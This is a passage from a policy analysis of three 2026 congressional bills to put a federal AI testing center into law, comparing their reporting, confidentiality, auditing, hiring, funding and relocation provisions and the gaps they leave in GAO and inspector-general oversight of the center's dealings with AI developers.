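Members of Congress have written three main proposals to establish the center in law. All three would require yearly reports to Congress, but the reports would not have to cover the terms of the center's agreements with developers. None would order GAO or the inspector general to review the center's dealings with developers. One would move the center out of NIST, so the visiting committee would no longer oversee it.

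### Where the bills stand

The oldest of the three is the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced in February. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk.

In June, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it borrows text from the Senate bill. The draft would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Most Democrats thought that provision too broad, and Transformer reported that it had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

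Obernolte then put part of the draft into a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, after adopting a rewritten text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Members added provisions on AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and AI systems that do AI research. According to the committee's summary, none of the amendments concerned oversight of the center.

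Any of these bills that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The AI developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed a 2024 bill to establish a permanent center, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). Carnegie Mellon University and Americans for Responsible Innovation also endorsed it, so the endorsements aren't a sign that the bill favored the companies.

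### What the bills would require

| | Great American AI Act draft | AI Security and Innovation Act | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO review of the center | No | No | No |
| Yearly report to Congress | Budget, goals, staffing gaps | Budget, goals, staffing gaps | Contributions from consortium members |
| Advisory board | Only expert panels on licenses for outside auditors | No | A consortium that includes developers |
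| New conflict-of-interest rules | For outside auditors of developers | No | None for the center's permanent staff |
| Publication of developer agreements | No | No | No |
| Location of the center | Commerce, outside NIST | NIST | NIST |

The sponsors left out a GAO review of the center even though they proposed other AI work for GAO. The Senate bill would have GAO report on regulations that hold back AI innovation, and the Great American AI Act draft would have it evaluate how federal agencies are adopting AI, according to FedScoop. On the day the House Science Committee approved the bill on the center, it also adopted an Obernolte amendment to another bill that would have GAO study liquid cooling for AI computers.

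#### Reports to Congress

Both House texts would require a report to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee within 90 days of the president's budget request. The report would have to describe the center's goals and the measures it uses to evaluate its own work. Committee members could use that requirement to ask how many days developers allow for each test, but the center could meet the requirement without mentioning any developer.

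The Great American AI Act draft would have the center's director write the report. The AI Security and Innovation Act would instead assign it to the commerce secretary, who could leave out a dispute between the center and the secretary's own office.

The Senate bill's report would cover the work of NIST's AI consortium, which NIST has not published. NIST would have to summarize members' contributions, which could show whether a developer had supplied models, data or staff. It would not have to list help, such as free computing, that a company gave under a separate agreement. The bill would also require NIST to consult the consortium at least quarterly, which would give developers regular chances to influence the center.

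#### What developers could keep secret

Both House texts would exempt from FOIA any information a developer gives the center for its work, and would forbid making it public without the developer's consent. Current law mainly protects trade secrets and confidential business information. The new rule could also cover an email from a developer objecting to a finding, even if the email contained no business secret. Journalists and the visiting committee would then be less likely to learn of the objection.

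The Senate bill would let a company decide which of the materials it volunteers are confidential, and only the company and the center would have access to those materials. Read literally, the bill could shut out evaluators from other agencies who take part in the center's tests.

Commerce Department lawyers might try to use the same clause against auditors. They would probably lose, because the clause names neither the inspector general nor GAO, but the dispute could delay an audit by months. Congress could prevent that by adding a sentence that preserves access for both bodies and for congressional committees.

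#### Agreements and published results

The AI Security and Innovation Act would require the center to set up a process for voluntary testing agreements with developers. Auditors, who currently have no founding statute to judge the center against, could then check whether the process existed and whether the center had followed it with each company.

The bill would also give the center's director clear authority to publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". It would not require the director to publish, and the White House could still press the director not to. If officials stopped publication again, as they did in June, auditors could at least ask whether the director had made the decision.

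Another clause would require the center's publications to follow the review procedures of NIST's laboratories, where the director considers this practicable. Auditors could then look for a skipped review or an unexplained late change. The clause would not help them with a report that the center never published.

#### People and hiring

All three proposals would make it easier to hire technical experts outside the normal civil service rules. The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow 15 such appointments at the center, while the Great American AI Act draft sets no limit. Both would allow pay up to the vice president's salary, which might help the center compete slightly better with AI developers for staff. The Senate bill would double NIST's existing allowance from 15 experts to 30.

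Both House texts also ask for advice on bringing in outside specialists through rotations and fellowships. Someone who came from a developer for a year and expected to return would have a reason not to upset that company. Existing ethics law would still apply, but none of the proposals would add a waiting period before the center's permanent staff could join a developer.

The Senate bill and the Great American AI Act draft each have a section on "certifications and audits of temporary fellows". Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary, lists rules for fellows from outside the government and audits by inspectors general among the Senate bill's requirements. The audits probably concern the fellows. If so, they could lead the inspector general to examine people on loan to the center, but not its permanent staff or test reports.

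#### Money

The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize $20 million a year for the center, and the draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million. An authorization permits spending, but Congress must still appropriate the money separately. Obernolte tried in committee to raise the $20 million to $100 million, but withdrew his amendment because he could not yet say how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

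The draft would also let the center charge large developers fees to cover its costs. The center could spend the fees without a further appropriation, which would weaken Congress's yearly control over its budget. It would have to set the fees through a public rulemaking, and they could not exceed its costs. A developer therefore couldn't cut its fee after a bad test result, whereas it could withdraw free computing. The draft does not ban free computing, so the center could accept it as well as the fees.

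The center may get extra money sooner through the annual spending bills. A co-sponsor quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, claimed to have worked on getting the center more money for fiscal 2027. It is unclear whether the spending or defense bills also impose reporting duties on the center.

### Outside auditors for developers

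The Great American AI Act draft would create a new kind of outside check, aimed at developers. It would apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The process would work as follows:

1. The center licenses private auditing organizations, which must show that they are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each large developer hires one of them, at least every six months, to check whether the developer is following its own safety plan and whether the plan is adequate.
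3. The developer gives the auditors unredacted records and access to its staff and systems.
4. The auditors send their report to the center's director, who can also ask for the supporting material.
5. The director can refer violations to the attorney general, and must revoke an auditor's license if the auditor loses its independence.

This would indirectly help the center's overseers. The inspector general can read any record available to the Commerce Department, and a developer's internal files might count as available once the director had a right to request them. GAO could read whatever the center had collected. Either body could compare a private auditor's findings with the center's test of the same model and ask why one found a serious flaw that the other missed.

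The center would also gain power that someone could misuse. Developers would choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor might win business by being lenient. Only the center could revoke an auditor's license. If a developer persuaded the center to license a weak auditor, the effects could last longer than those of one softened test report. The draft has detailed conflict-of-interest rules for the auditors but adds none for the officials who would license them.

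A separate part of the draft would protect a developer's employees and contractors from retaliation if they reported violations of federal AI law to regulators, law enforcement or Congress. An employee fired for reporting violations could win reinstatement and double back pay. This would narrow a gap in current law, which may not protect a developer's engineer who calls the inspector general's hotline. But the protection might not cover an engineer who reported a phone call asking the center to soften a report, because the call might not break any AI law.

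Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the part on independent audits as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill may face opposition from the White House, which Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described as skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

#### The White House accord

The administration has preferred a voluntary approach. On September 29, President Trump and leading AI companies signed an accord under which the companies would use outside auditors and strengthen their internal controls, the Associated Press reported. These audits would examine the companies, not the center, so they would not show whether the center had treated a developer leniently.

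Unlike the draft act, the accord has no legal force. An auditor's report might stay with the company that paid for it. The inspector general could subpoena the report for an inquiry into the center, but GAO would normally have no right to it unless the company gave a copy to the government.

### Moving the center

Supporters of a permanent center argue that a law would protect it from political changes. Obernolte told a House hearing that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to create a new agency, MeriTalk reported. But both House texts would have the commerce secretary appoint the center's director, and neither gives the director a fixed term or protection from removal, so the department could still replace a director within days, as it did with Collin Burns.

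The Great American AI Act draft would change oversight of the center by moving it out of NIST while keeping it in Commerce. The inspector general and GAO would keep their powers, but the visiting committee would lose its role because its statute covers only NIST. The draft does not replace the committee with another advisory body for the center. The AI Security and Innovation Act would leave the center in NIST but let the secretary study moving it to another part of Commerce.

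Some House members have considered moving the center from Commerce to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. Energy has national security expertise and supercomputers, but Transformer noted that the department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving the center there would not end the government's ties to the firms it tests.

Any of these moves would also put the center under another department's inspector general instead of Commerce's. The change would matter most at the Department of War, where the Inspector General Act lets the secretary stop certain inquiries that involve intelligence or other sensitive national security matters. The commerce secretary has no such power. GAO could still review the center in any department.

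#### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. It is unclear whether the Force can give the center orders or will take over any of its testing.

If the Force did direct the center's work, the Commerce inspector general could demand the emails the Force sent to the center, but could only request the Force's internal records. GAO's access would depend on where the Force kept its files. If they were in Clayton's intelligence office, officials might argue that they related to foreign intelligence and that GAO could not sue for them. That argument would be weaker for records of a dispute over an American company's safety test than for records of an assessment of a Chinese model.

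### Stronger checks and the objections to them

Congress could go further than any of these bills by ordering GAO to review the center every two years. It could also require the center to give the congressional committees that oversee it the full text of each developer agreement and a count of the changes developers requested to test reports. The reviews and agreements would cover all six points of contact, at least through the center's own files. The count would show whether pressure on test reports was growing.

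Developers might respond by leaving the voluntary program, although these steps would give auditors no new access to a company's own files. A company that left might also wait longer for government approval of its releases, because it would lack the record of testing by the center that helped Anthropic and OpenAI get approval for wider releases in June and July.

Secrets could also leak, and the risk varies with the document. Test logs could show an attacker how to defeat a model's safeguards, but an agreement's publication rules reveal little about how the model works. Auditors could read the most sensitive logs on site at the center, without taking copies. Sharing with Congress is harder to control, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they disclose in debate.

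The burden on staff may be the hardest objection to answer. The Great American AI Act draft gives the center's director 27 duties, and the people who could best explain a disputed test to auditors are also needed to run the next one. Testers could reduce this work by logging each change to a finding when they make it, with the reason and the name of the person who asked for it. Auditors could then check a sample without asking staff to reconstruct old decisions.

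Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that Congress might do nothing for a while, then rush to strengthen the center after a frightening incident. Lawmakers in a hurry could easily give the center more money and power without deciding who should check how it used them.
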